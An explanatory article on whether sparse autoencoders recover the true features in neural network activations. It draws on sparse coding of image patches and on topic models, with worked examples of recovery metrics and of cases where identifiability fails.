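# Do sparse autoencoders recover the true features behind neural network activations?

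## What a sparse autoencoder does and what "ground truth" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer, one vector for each image or each token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE rebuilds each activation by adding together a few directions, in suitable amounts, from a long learned list called its dictionary. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. It descends from the sparse coding of images, and researchers first showed that SAEs could recover known features on artificial data. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) then used one to decompose the activations of a small language model. Much of the interest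 in SAEs rests on the stronger claim that the directions in the dictionary are, at least roughly, the components from which the activation arose.

### Mixed neurons and superposition

Many neurons have no single meaning, although neurons would be the obvious units for explaining a network. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. A neuron in a classic vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) called polysemanticity one of the obstacles to understanding networks, because such neurons can't be described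 concisely.

The proposed reason is superposition, a hypothesis that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is on, measurements along neighbouring directions also move slightly away from zero.

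Sparsity keeps the error from sharing dimensions low, since features that are rarely on are rarely on together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension. One adds 1 to its value and the other subtracts 1. A decoder that assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second is right except when both are on and cancel. If each is on independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored only the first feature would have an error of p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

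None of this proves that trained language models work this way, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for it. If two features sit on two separate neurons and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and there are still only two features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoding rule must recover all the features to within a stated tolerance. Polysemantic neurons are thus a good reason to study directions instead of neurons, but they do not show that a layer holds more features than dimensions.

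### The model and the network that fits it

The assumption behind SAEs fits on one line:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here x is an activation, each f is a fixed direction of length 1, and each a is the strength of that feature for the input. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero and the rest are positive. The number of features, n, may exceed the number of dimensions of x. A feature can still be a complicated function of the input, such as "this text is in French". Elhage and colleagues stress that only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be addition. The linear representation hypothesis is the further assumption that networks store concepts as directions that add up. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

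An observer sees only the x's and must work out both the directions and the strengths. An SAE attempts this in two steps. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, with z for the latents:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, subtracts an offset from the activation, multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets many of the results to zero. The simplest choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of z are called latents, and the number of latents is the SAE's width, which is usually much larger than the dimension of x. The second line, the decoder, adds up the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its latent. Each column is one direction in the dictionary. If recovery succeeds, the columns match the f's and the latents match the a's.

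Training adjusts both steps to lower a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations and without any labels:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes using many latents, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the first. The natural penalty would be the number of active latents (averaged over inputs, this is called L0), but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, which improves a network by following slopes, can't use it. The original SAEs therefore penalized the sum of the latents' absolute values, the L1 norm. Training could lower this penalty without changing the output by halving every latent and doubling every decoder column. Barez and colleagues say the decoder columns are held at length 1 to prevent this.

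Several versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they keep latents off:

- An L1 SAE penalises the sum of the latents, which drives small values to zero but also makes the surviving ones too small, an effect known as shrinkage.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each input, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE spreads the same budget over a whole batch of inputs, which, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, leaves more latents for complex inputs and fewer for simple ones.
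- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and blocks everything below.
- A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nesting dolls, takes over one of these rules, usually BatchTopK, and also requires the first few latents to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that contains them, and so on up to the full width, so that general features tend to settle in the early latents.

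### Three directions in a plane

Three colours can illustrate what recovery requires. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) places them in a plane as arrows of length 1, each 120 degrees from the other two: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The colours are in superposition because there are three features but only two dimensions.

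Suppose only one colour is on at a time, at varying brightness. The data points then form three rays from the origin, and the directions of those rays, which are visible in a plot, are the dictionary. The strengths are just as easy to recover. Projecting a red point of brightness t onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving the correct strength for each colour.

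When two colours are on at once, the points fill the whole plane and the rays no longer stand out. Someone who already knows the three directions can still explain each point in only one way using at most two colours, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note. But the simple encoder now makes errors. Red at strength 2 and green at strength 1 give measurements of 1.5 along red and 0 along green, so the encoder understates red and misses green entirely, even with a perfect dictionary. Older sparse coding methods avoid such errors by searching for the best strengths for each data point. An SAE replaces this search with one fixed formula, which makes it fast enough for language models.

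If all three colours can be on at once, a point no longer determines their strengths. Red at strength 1/3 lands on the same point as red at 1 with green and blue at 2/3 each. All three at equal strength land on the origin, which is also where the point lies when nothing is on, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

The claim that an SAE found the true features is ambiguous, because "true" can refer to the world, the activations or the network's computation. For example, the three colours could be lamps in front of a camera, with a network storing their brightness in the plane as above.

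In the first sense, the ground truth is the causes that generated the data, which include the lamps and, say, the mains voltage that makes them all flicker. In the second sense, it is the directions present in the activations, here the three arrows. In the third, it is the variables the network uses in its computation. If the network's only task is to indicate whether the red lamp is lit, its later layers may use only the red direction.

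An SAE can succeed in one sense and fail in another. The mains voltage affected every picture, but if the network kept no trace of it, even a well-trained SAE won't recover it. If the green and blue lamps are on one switch and always shine equally, their two arrows add up to a single arrow pointing directly away from red. An SAE that returns this arrow describes the activations perfectly but doesn't identify the two lamps as separate causes.

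Recovering a direction from the activations does not show that the network uses it. An SAE may find the blue direction exactly, and a probe (a simple classifier trained with labels) may read the blue lamp from it without error, even though the later layers do not use it. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features on six levels and place the recovery of a direction and its causal role in the network on separate levels. A causal effect also does not show that a learned direction is a true one. If a learned direction points halfway between red and green, adding it to an activation raises the measurement along red, so the network's output about the red lamp may well change, although the learned direction is not one of the three arrows. The network may also have been using a direction even if deleting it changes nothing, because a second pathway can carry the same information, as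 Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

The first and second senses are the easiest to confuse because they coincide in artificial data. The researcher creates this data by choosing a list of directions, drawing their strengths at random and adding up the scaled directions, so the causes of the data are the directions in it. The third sense doesn't apply because no network computes anything with the result. In a trained network, the first two senses no longer coincide because learned processing sits between the world and the activations.

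Whether people can understand a feature is a separate question. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans find interpretable, but they preferred a working definition of features as properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They reasoned that a network might learn something real, for instance about protein folding, that people have no concept for yet. Being easy to label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a latent to be right in any of the three senses.

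### Measuring recovery

Where someone holds the list of true directions, researchers can score an SAE against it. The basic tool is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between a learned direction d and a true one f:

cos(d, f) = d·f / (‖d‖ ‖f‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths. Whether a value is good depends on the space. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so 0.5 is much higher than they would usually give. In the plane of the three colours, every direction lies within 60 degrees of some arrow, so 0.5 is the lowest similarity a learned direction can have with its nearest arrow.

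An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so scoring the whole dictionary requires a rule for pairing them with the true features. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, takes the best-matching latent for each true feature and averages the similarities. Its weakness is that one latent can be the best match for several features. Suppose two true features lie 20 degrees apart, one latent points halfway between them, and a second latent is perpendicular to both. Each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first latent, so the dictionary scores 0.98 even though it has merged the two features.

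One-to-one matched similarity fixes this by pairing each latent with at most one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the absolute values of all the cosines, use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total, and average over the pairs to get the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. In the example above, one of the two features must be paired with the useless latent, so the score falls to 0.49. But the average covers only matched pairs. If the dictionary has fewer latents than there are true features, the unmatched features don't lower the score, so a narrow SAE can score high while recovering only a small fraction of the true features.

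These measures concern directions, but an encoder can miss a feature even when the dictionary contains its exact direction, as the example of red at 2 and green at 1 showed. The F1 score of firing measures how well a latent detects its matching feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is on, and recall, the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires.

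F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is on for 100 inputs and its latent fires on 80, 60 of them correctly, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. F1 doesn't measure how strongly the latent fires. It also depends on how latents are paired with true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the feature whose direction is closest, whereas *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) pairs it with the feature that correlates best with its firing.

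These measures exclude reconstruction error because an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without having learned anything. Researchers usually report reconstruction error as explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activations, so 1 means perfect reconstruction. For example, an SAE with a ReLU encoder and four latents in the plane, pointing right, left, up and down, can score 1. It reconstructs every point exactly, whether the data form three rays or a shapeless cloud, but none of its latents matches the green arrow or the blue one.

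Requiring sparsity as well helps in some cases. Rotating the three true arrows by 60 degrees gives a different dictionary. If only one colour is on at a time, this dictionary needs two latents for every point where the true one needs one. That doubles the L1 penalty, so the penalty favours the true arrows. If two colours are usually on, the rotated dictionary can still represent every point exactly with at most two latents, even though its arrows are as far from the true ones as the plane allows. Both dictionaries then allow perfect reconstruction within the same limit on active latents, and only a comparison with the true arrows can tell them apart. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery of a known structure as "a separate endpoint" from the reconstruction and sparsity that training rewards. Unlike any measure of recovery, though, reconstruction error can be computed without knowing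 the true features.

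## Image patches and the discovery of edges

In 1996, Olshausen and Field published the best-known result of sparse coding in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They trained a dictionary on small patches of photographs of natural scenery, and most of the patterns it learned were short edges, each with its own position and angle. They wanted to explain simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex of mammals that respond to edges and bars. Their experiments also bear on whether sparse coding recovers true features, because they ran the same algorithm on images assembled from known parts and on photographs, whose true parts are unknown.

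### The model and its controlled tests

A patch of 16 × 16 pixels is a list of 256 brightness values. Olshausen and Field modelled a patch I as a sum of fixed patterns φ, which they called basis functions, each weighted by a coefficient a. SAEs assume the same form for activations. Unlike an SAE's latents, the coefficients can be negative, so one pattern can represent both an edge that is bright on the left and one that is bright on the right.

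Training looks for the patterns and coefficients that minimize a cost:

E = ‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, as in an SAE. In the second, σ sets the scale of the coefficients, and the function S gives a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread out. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results; |x| gives the L1 penalty. With log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, the penalty is 1.39 for two coefficients of 1 and 1.10 for a single coefficient of √2, which has the same sum of squares.

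The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the patterns fixed, it searches for the coefficients that minimize E for the current patch. A coefficient grows if its pattern matches the patch and shrinks if other active patterns already account for the match, and the penalty pulls it towards zero throughout. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, pointed out that when patterns overlap, this search recruits only the ones a patch needs, so the coefficients are not a purely linear function of the image. In the other step the coefficients stay fixed and each pattern changes slightly:

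Δφᵢ ∝ average of aᵢ(I − Î)

Here Î is the reconstruction. If a pattern tends to be on when the reconstruction is too dark at some pixel, the pattern becomes brighter at that pixel. The algorithm also rescales the patterns so that every coefficient keeps the same variance. This prevents it from lowering the sparsity penalty by shrinking the coefficients and enlarging the patterns, just as fixing the length of the decoder columns does in an SAE.

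Olshausen and Field gave a probabilistic interpretation of E in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996). Minimizing E finds the most probable coefficients, assuming that images are sums of patterns plus noise and that the coefficients are independent and usually close to zero. The method can therefore identify the parts correctly only to the extent that these assumptions about how images arise are true.

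For the controlled tests, Olshausen and Field built images from known, sparsely active components, so the model's assumptions held by construction. In the first set, the components were single pixels, each with an independent strength drawn from an exponential distribution, so most strengths were near zero. The second set used gratings, which are striped patterns that fill the whole image, with strengths drawn in the same way. The last set used Gabor functions, which are stripes that fade out away from a centre and look like short, soft edges. These overlapped, so their directions were not perpendicular. Starting from random patterns, Olshausen and Field recovered the components in all three sets. They showed the match in pictures and gave no numerical score, but pixels and gratings are distinct enough to compare easily by eye.

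### Why principal components miss edges

Principal component analysis (PCA) was the obvious alternative, and earlier researchers had tried it on images. It finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and its coefficients are uncorrelated. The images made of sparse pixels show its weakness. Every pixel in them varies equally and independently, so the data have the same variance in every direction, and any set of perpendicular directions qualifies as principal components. Requiring sparsity singles out the pixel directions, because the coefficients are mostly near zero only when the directions line up with the pixels.

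PCA gives a definite answer on photographs, but the components it finds are not edges. Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches and found patterns that spread over the whole patch, most of them unlike anything known from the visual cortex. The leading components do look oriented. To check whether edges in the scenes caused this, they considered noise with the same amplitude spectrum as natural images (the same amount of variation at each spatial frequency) but with the positions of the waves scrambled. This noise contains no edges, yet its principal components look identical to those of the photographs. The apparent orientation comes from the few low-frequency waves that make up the leading components.

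PCA uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which determine only the amplitude spectrum. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, and pairwise correlations don't capture this alignment. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with an image of squiggly lines. They measured how every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart varied together, then generated a new image with the same pairwise statistics, which had no lines. When they instead matched the joint statistics of all nine pixels in 3 × 3 blocks, the new image had lines again. To find edges, a method therefore has to respond to relations among at least three pixels at once, which a sparsity penalty does indirectly.

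### Edges in photographs

For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of 512 × 512 pixels, taken in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs to remove the highest spatial frequencies and even out the rest, since the squared error would otherwise have depended mostly on the low ones. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 patches, updating the functions after every 100 patches. The result was stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations. Apart from some low-frequency patterns, nearly all the functions occupied a small part of the patch, had an orientation and responded to a limited range of spatial frequencies. Together they covered the available positions, angles and scales.

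The learned functions also made the coefficients sparser. Kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near zero and a few lie far out, rose from 7.0 to 20. The entropy of a coefficient, roughly the number of bits needed to record it at a fixed precision, fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The squared error was 10% of the variance of the images. Both starting values were measured with random functions under the same penalty, so the penalty alone produced a kurtosis of 7.0, and only the rise to 20 came from adapting the functions to the photographs.

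*The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) also found edges, using a different method called independent component analysis (ICA). ICA also assumes that an image is a sum of patterns, but it tries to make their coefficients statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes with trees and leaves. Most of the filters were localized and oriented, and their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA.

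The agreement shows that edges do not depend on one particular cost function. It is weaker evidence about how images are generated, because both methods assume that an image is a sum of components, and the version of ICA used here also favours sparse ones. Bell and Sejnowski called the hidden quantities "causes" but warned that an independent solution may not exist, and an algorithm of this kind returns a set of filters even when there is no such solution. The results also depended on how the images were prepared. On Bell and Sejnowski's own pictures, the basis functions looked like edges running across the patch, but on Olshausen and Field's filtered pictures, the same algorithm gave small, Gabor-like basis functions at several scales.

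Olshausen and Field could compare their functions with measurements of simple cells. The functions spanned 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average and were 1.3 times as long as wide, while simple cells spanned about 1.5 octaves and were about twice as long as wide. This resemblance is evidence about how the brain encodes images, but not about what produced the images, since a brain could use edges simply because they make a compact code.

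### Objects that hide one another

The physical causes of a photograph, such as surfaces, light and the position of the camera, do not combine by addition. If a branch of brightness 0.3 crosses in front of one of brightness 0.8, the camera records 0.3 at the crossing rather than the sum, 1.1, because the nearer branch hides the farther one. Sparse coding's first assumption, additivity, therefore fails wherever one object covers another, which is where many edges occur.

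Shelton, Sheikh and colleagues (2015), in *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding*, tested how this affects recovery. They drew hundreds of overlapping opaque strokes of random brightness, width, length and position, cut the picture into 61,009 patches of 9 × 9 pixels with up to five strokes each, and added noise. They trained two kinds of model on these patches. One was ordinary sparse coding with an L1 penalty, at three strengths. The other gives each pixel the largest value among the active components instead of their sum. At the crossing of the two branches, this maximum rule gives 0.8. It still only approximates hiding, because it is right only when the brighter object is in front.

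The maximum model learned components that each contained a single stroke, and the number it used for a patch rose almost in step with the true number of strokes. Ordinary sparse coding learned no stroke-like components at any of the three penalties, and enlarging its dictionary from 100 to 256 components did not help. With the weakest penalty, it reconstructed the patches far better than any other model, but it used nearly 80 of its 100 components for every patch, whether the patch held one stroke or five. Anyone choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would therefore have picked the one least like the truth. When sparse coding was made as sparse as the maximum model, it reconstructed the patches less well than that model and still learned no stroke-like components.

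Shelton and colleagues also tested the maximum model on images of overlapping bars generated by the maximum rule, and it recovered the bars. In both this test and the 1996 tests, the data followed the algorithm's own rule. The strokes followed neither rule exactly, so they are the more informative case, although "stroke-like" is again a judgement by eye. Because strokes can have any position and angle, there is also no finite list of them that a dictionary of 100 entries could match one by one.

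The assumed rule for combining components also affects which components a model learns from photographs. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, trained two models on the same patches. The models differed only in whether active components were added together or the one with the largest magnitude set the value of each pixel. Both learned many Gabor-like edges, but the maximum model learned a much higher share of round, blob-like functions. It also needed only four or five components for a typical patch, compared with seven or eight for the additive model. Bornschein and colleagues attribute the higher share of blobs to the combination rule, because two crossed edges add up to something like a blob, whereas no combination of edges makes one under the maximum rule. The visual cortex of macaques, ferrets and mice contains many cells that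 respond to such round patterns, so resemblance to neurons does not clearly favour the additive model.

In the example patches that Bornschein and colleagues show, the maximum model's components usually correspond to a visible branch or corner, while those of ordinary sparse coding correspond more loosely. But ordinary sparse coding reconstructed the same patches far more accurately, with relative errors of 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the maximum model. Most of that gap arose because the maximum model could only switch its components on or off, not because it models occlusion. An additive model with the same restriction had errors of 0.37 to 0.47.

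Other researchers have modelled occlusion more fully. In *Occlusive Components Analysis*, Lücke, Turner and colleagues used one set of hidden variables for which objects are present and another for their order in depth. In *Efficient Occlusive Components Analysis*, Henniges, Turner and colleagues (2014) used a later version of this method to extract the generating components from images of coloured bars and from more realistic data. *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves* examines a Gaussian mixture, which treats each patch as a draw from one of several bell-shaped clouds of data rather than as a sum of edges. The mixture rivals the best models of natural images at assigning them high probability and at removing noise. Its main properties follow from a simplified "dead leaves" model, in which opaque shapes cover one another like leaves on the ground. Because a model can fit photographs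 well without adding edges together, the fit of an additive dictionary cannot show that edges generated the images.

### Larger dictionaries

If photographs contained a fixed list of parts, a large enough dictionary should settle on that list. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, doubled the number of functions and got mostly the same kind, with positions, orientations and scales sampled more densely. Larger increases changed the kind of function. In 2009 Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, began with 100 functions, about as many as the filtered patches had independent dimensions. These looked like ordinary Gabor functions. They then trained dictionaries about 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large, each with 10%, 5% or 1% of the coefficients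 active.

As the dictionary's size or sparsity increased, the single group of Gabor functions broke up. The largest and sparsest dictionary, with 1,024 functions, contained long ridges, round blobs of several sizes, and gratings. Olshausen and colleagues thought it plausible that the ridges encode contours and the blobs encode corners, junctions and the ends of lines. That would make the large dictionary a finer description than the small one. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (2013), Olshausen found that such dictionaries represent images with a smaller L1 norm at the same accuracy, but improve denoising only modestly. But the components learned from natural images were Gabor functions at one setting and three different families at another, and the photographs don't determine which setting is correct.

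One reason is that an edge can lie at any position and any angle. Olshausen and colleagues observe that a feature in an image seldom matches one basis function exactly and more often falls between two or more, which represent it in combination. A larger set of functions covers the possible positions and angles more finely, but no single function is a natural unit of the image. Because neighbouring functions often represent the same feature together, their coefficients depend on each other, contrary to the assumption of independence. Olshausen and colleagues therefore paired the functions and described each pair by an amplitude, for how strongly the feature is present, and a phase, for where it lies. When trained on nature films, the pairs learned to represent a feature that moves smoothly across the patch.

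### Dictionaries without training

People have also judged dictionaries by how useful they are for tasks such as recognizing objects. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, asked how much of that usefulness comes from the learned patterns. They paired several kinds of dictionary with several kinds of encoder. Two of the dictionaries involved no learning, one made of random noise and the other of inputs picked at random from the training data. They then used a linear classifier to identify the object in each picture.

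With sparse coding as the encoder, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dictionary | CIFAR-10 | NORB | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.0 | 93.8 | 67.2 |
| Randomly picked inputs | 76.6 | 95.0 | 72.6 |
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5 | 94.1 | 72.6 |

Coates and Ng used pixels from the image collections CIFAR-10 and NORB, and ready-made descriptors of small image regions for Caltech 101. Randomly picked inputs came within two points of the learned dictionary on CIFAR-10, tied with it on Caltech 101 and beat it on NORB. On CIFAR-10, the dictionary from an early kind of sparse autoencoder scored 76.5, almost the same as the randomly picked inputs. Noise scored below the learned dictionary on all three datasets, though by only 0.3 points on NORB.

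Changing the encoder could make a larger difference. A dictionary learned by a simple method similar to clustering scored 71.4% on CIFAR-10 with its own encoder, which allows one active component per patch, and 78.7% with sparse coding as the encoder. A plain threshold, which is close to what an SAE's encoder does, worked as well as sparse coding on CIFAR-10 but fell behind when there were few labelled examples. Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary mainly has to spread its entries over the region where the data lie, and they expected learning the dictionary to matter more when it is small. Their CIFAR-10 dictionaries had 1,600 entries for 108-dimensional patches.

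The experiment shows that success at classification is poor evidence of recovery, since a dictionary of randomly picked patches can support classification about as well as a learned one. It doesn't show that a dictionary's content is irrelevant, because the patches come from real photographs and contain edges themselves. Random dictionaries have since also served as a control for SAEs on language models.

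The strongest result here is still that the algorithm found the parts of artificial images that really were sparse sums. Photographs have edges that a sparse code can exploit, and the gains in kurtosis and entropy measure how well it does so. Showing that the learned edges are also the causes of the pictures would require scenes with recorded surfaces and lighting, and the strokes suggest that an additive dictionary would do badly on such scenes. Curve detectors inside a trained vision network are easier to check, because researchers can inspect the weights that compute them.

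## Documents as mixtures of topics

Addition is a more natural assumption for documents than for images, because a newspaper article about two subjects contains words from both, whereas a near object in a photograph hides whatever lies behind it. Topic models make this assumption explicit by treating each document as a mixture of topics shared by the whole collection. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A sports topic might give "goal" a high probability and "senate" a very low one.

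### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. It assumes that each document arises as follows:

1. Draw the number of words, N.
2. Draw the topic proportions θ, a list of shares that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution over such lists.
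3. For each of the N positions, draw a topic according to θ, then draw a word from that topic's probabilities.

Word order plays no part in this, so a document reduces to a count for each word. If T₁ to T_K are the topics, the expected counts are:

E[counts] = N(θ₁T₁ + θ₂T₂ + … + θ_KT_K)

Suppose a 600-word article is half politics, a third sports and a sixth entertainment. If "score" has a probability of 0.002 in politics, 0.012 in sports and 0.006 in entertainment, it should appear 600 × (0.001 + 0.004 + 0.001) = 3.6 times on average. An SAE's decoder computes the same kind of sum, with the topics as dictionary directions and the shares multiplied by the article's length as latents. Unlike an SAE, LDA doesn't allow a topic to have negative entries. The actual counts also vary around their expected values because each word is drawn separately at random.

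Fitting the model means working backwards from the counts to the topics and shares. An exact calculation is intractable, so Blei and colleagues approximated it. They fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles and named some of them after their most probable words. The top 15 words of the topic they called "Education" include "school", "students" and "teachers", but also "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian presidents, Manigat and Namphy, so this topic seems to merge two subjects. In a new article about grants from the William Randolph Hearst Foundation, the model found four main topics. It assigned the words of the foundation's name to several topics, an error that Blei and colleagues blamed on the model ignoring word order. They made "no epistemological claims" about the topics beyond their use in representing probabilities of words.

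### Two pairs of topics for the same documents

That caution is justified even when documents really are mixtures of topics. Suppose there are only four words, and the true topics are A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Every document mixes the two, with A's share somewhere between 20% and 80%. Now consider a different pair:

A' = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)
B' = (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4)

A document that is 60% A and 40% B has word probabilities of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). Two thirds of A' and one third of B' give exactly the same probabilities. In general, a share t of A corresponds to a share (5t − 1)/3 of A', which runs from 0 to 1 as t runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Either pair of topics can therefore describe every document, and if the shares can take any values, more documents won't help to choose between them.

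Further assumptions about the shares can favor the false topics, A' and B', over the true ones, A and B. If A's share is spread evenly between 20% and 80%, the share of A' is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which is a Dirichlet distribution. LDA can then reproduce the documents exactly with A' and B', but not with A and B, because every Dirichlet distribution gives some probability to shares below 20% or above 80%. Preferring fewer topics per document doesn't help either, since a document at either end of A's range needs both true topics but only one false one.

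The error is also easy to miss when scoring the result, because the cosine similarity between A and A' is 0.97 even though a fifth of the probability in A' falls on words that A never produces. A document devoted entirely to A would rule out the false pair, since describing it would require shares of 4/3 for A' and −1/3 for B', and shares cannot be negative.

### Anchor words

Before 2012, methods with proven guarantees either assumed that each document has only one topic or recovered only the span of the topics, which is the set of all their weighted sums. In the four-word example, the span is a plane that contains A and B but also A' and B'. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, replaced the assumption about documents with one about words. They assumed that every topic has an anchor word, with probability at least p in that topic and zero in all others. Their example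 is "soccer" for sports. A document that contains an anchor word must be at least partly about that word's topic, though not every document on the topic has to contain the word.

In the four-word example, every word is an anchor for A or B. A' and B' have no anchors, because each gives some probability to all four words. If each topic must have an anchor word, A and B are the only pair that fits these documents.

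The method uses how often words occur together to build a profile of each word, which lists the probabilities of the other words in the same documents. If topic A's share of a document is spread evenly between 20% and 80%, the first word's profile is (0.28, 0.28, 0.22, 0.22) and the third word's is (0.22, 0.22, 0.28, 0.28). An anchor word's profile reflects a single topic, and any other word's profile is a weighted average of the anchors' profiles. The anchors are therefore the corners of the cloud of profiles, and a geometric search can find them. The weights in the averages then give the topics. If a word's profile is three quarters that of "soccer" and one quarter that of "senate", three quarters of its occurrences come from the sports topic. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012) keeps these two steps but uses a new, probabilistic method for the second.

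Arora, Ge and Moitra proved that the recovered topics come arbitrarily close to the true ones as the number of documents grows, even if each document is short. But the estimated share of each topic in a short document stays rough however many documents there are, because even someone who knows the topics exactly can only roughly estimate the mixture in a 100-word text.

As *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) points out, the proof requires anchor words to exist. Arora, Ge and Moitra considered this a mild assumption, partly because topics that other methods had fitted to real text usually satisfy it, but fitted topics may differ from the true ones. *A provable SVD-based algorithm for learning topics in dominant admixture corpus* (2014) objects that the assumption is demanding. If "run" is the anchor for baseball and p is 0.1, one in ten words of a text on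 baseball must be "run". A smaller p is more realistic, but the number of documents in the guarantee can grow with the sixth power of 1/p, so lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 can multiply it by a million.

Word counts alone can't always show whether the anchor-word assumption holds. If A' and B' were the true topics, and documents mixed them in all proportions from 0 to 100%, the counts would be the same and the anchor method would still return A and B, wrongly. *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) cites a proof by Javadi and Montanari that recovery is also possible under a weaker uniqueness assumption, which includes anchor words as a special case. In a neural network, the closest counterpart of an anchor word would be a neuron that responds to only one feature. Polysemantic neurons respond to several, so SAEs need a different justification.

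### Better fit and less meaningful topics

No one has a list of the true topics in real documents, so researchers often judged topic models by the probability they gave to unseen documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether models that do better on this measure also find topics that make sense to people. They compared LDA, an older method called pLSI, and the correlated topic model, which allows some topics to appear together more often than others. They fitted these models, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia.

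In the main test, people saw the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. If the topic is coherent, the intruder should be easy to spot, like "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". In a second test, people saw four topics alongside the title and opening of a document, and had to find the topic that the model had not assigned to the document.

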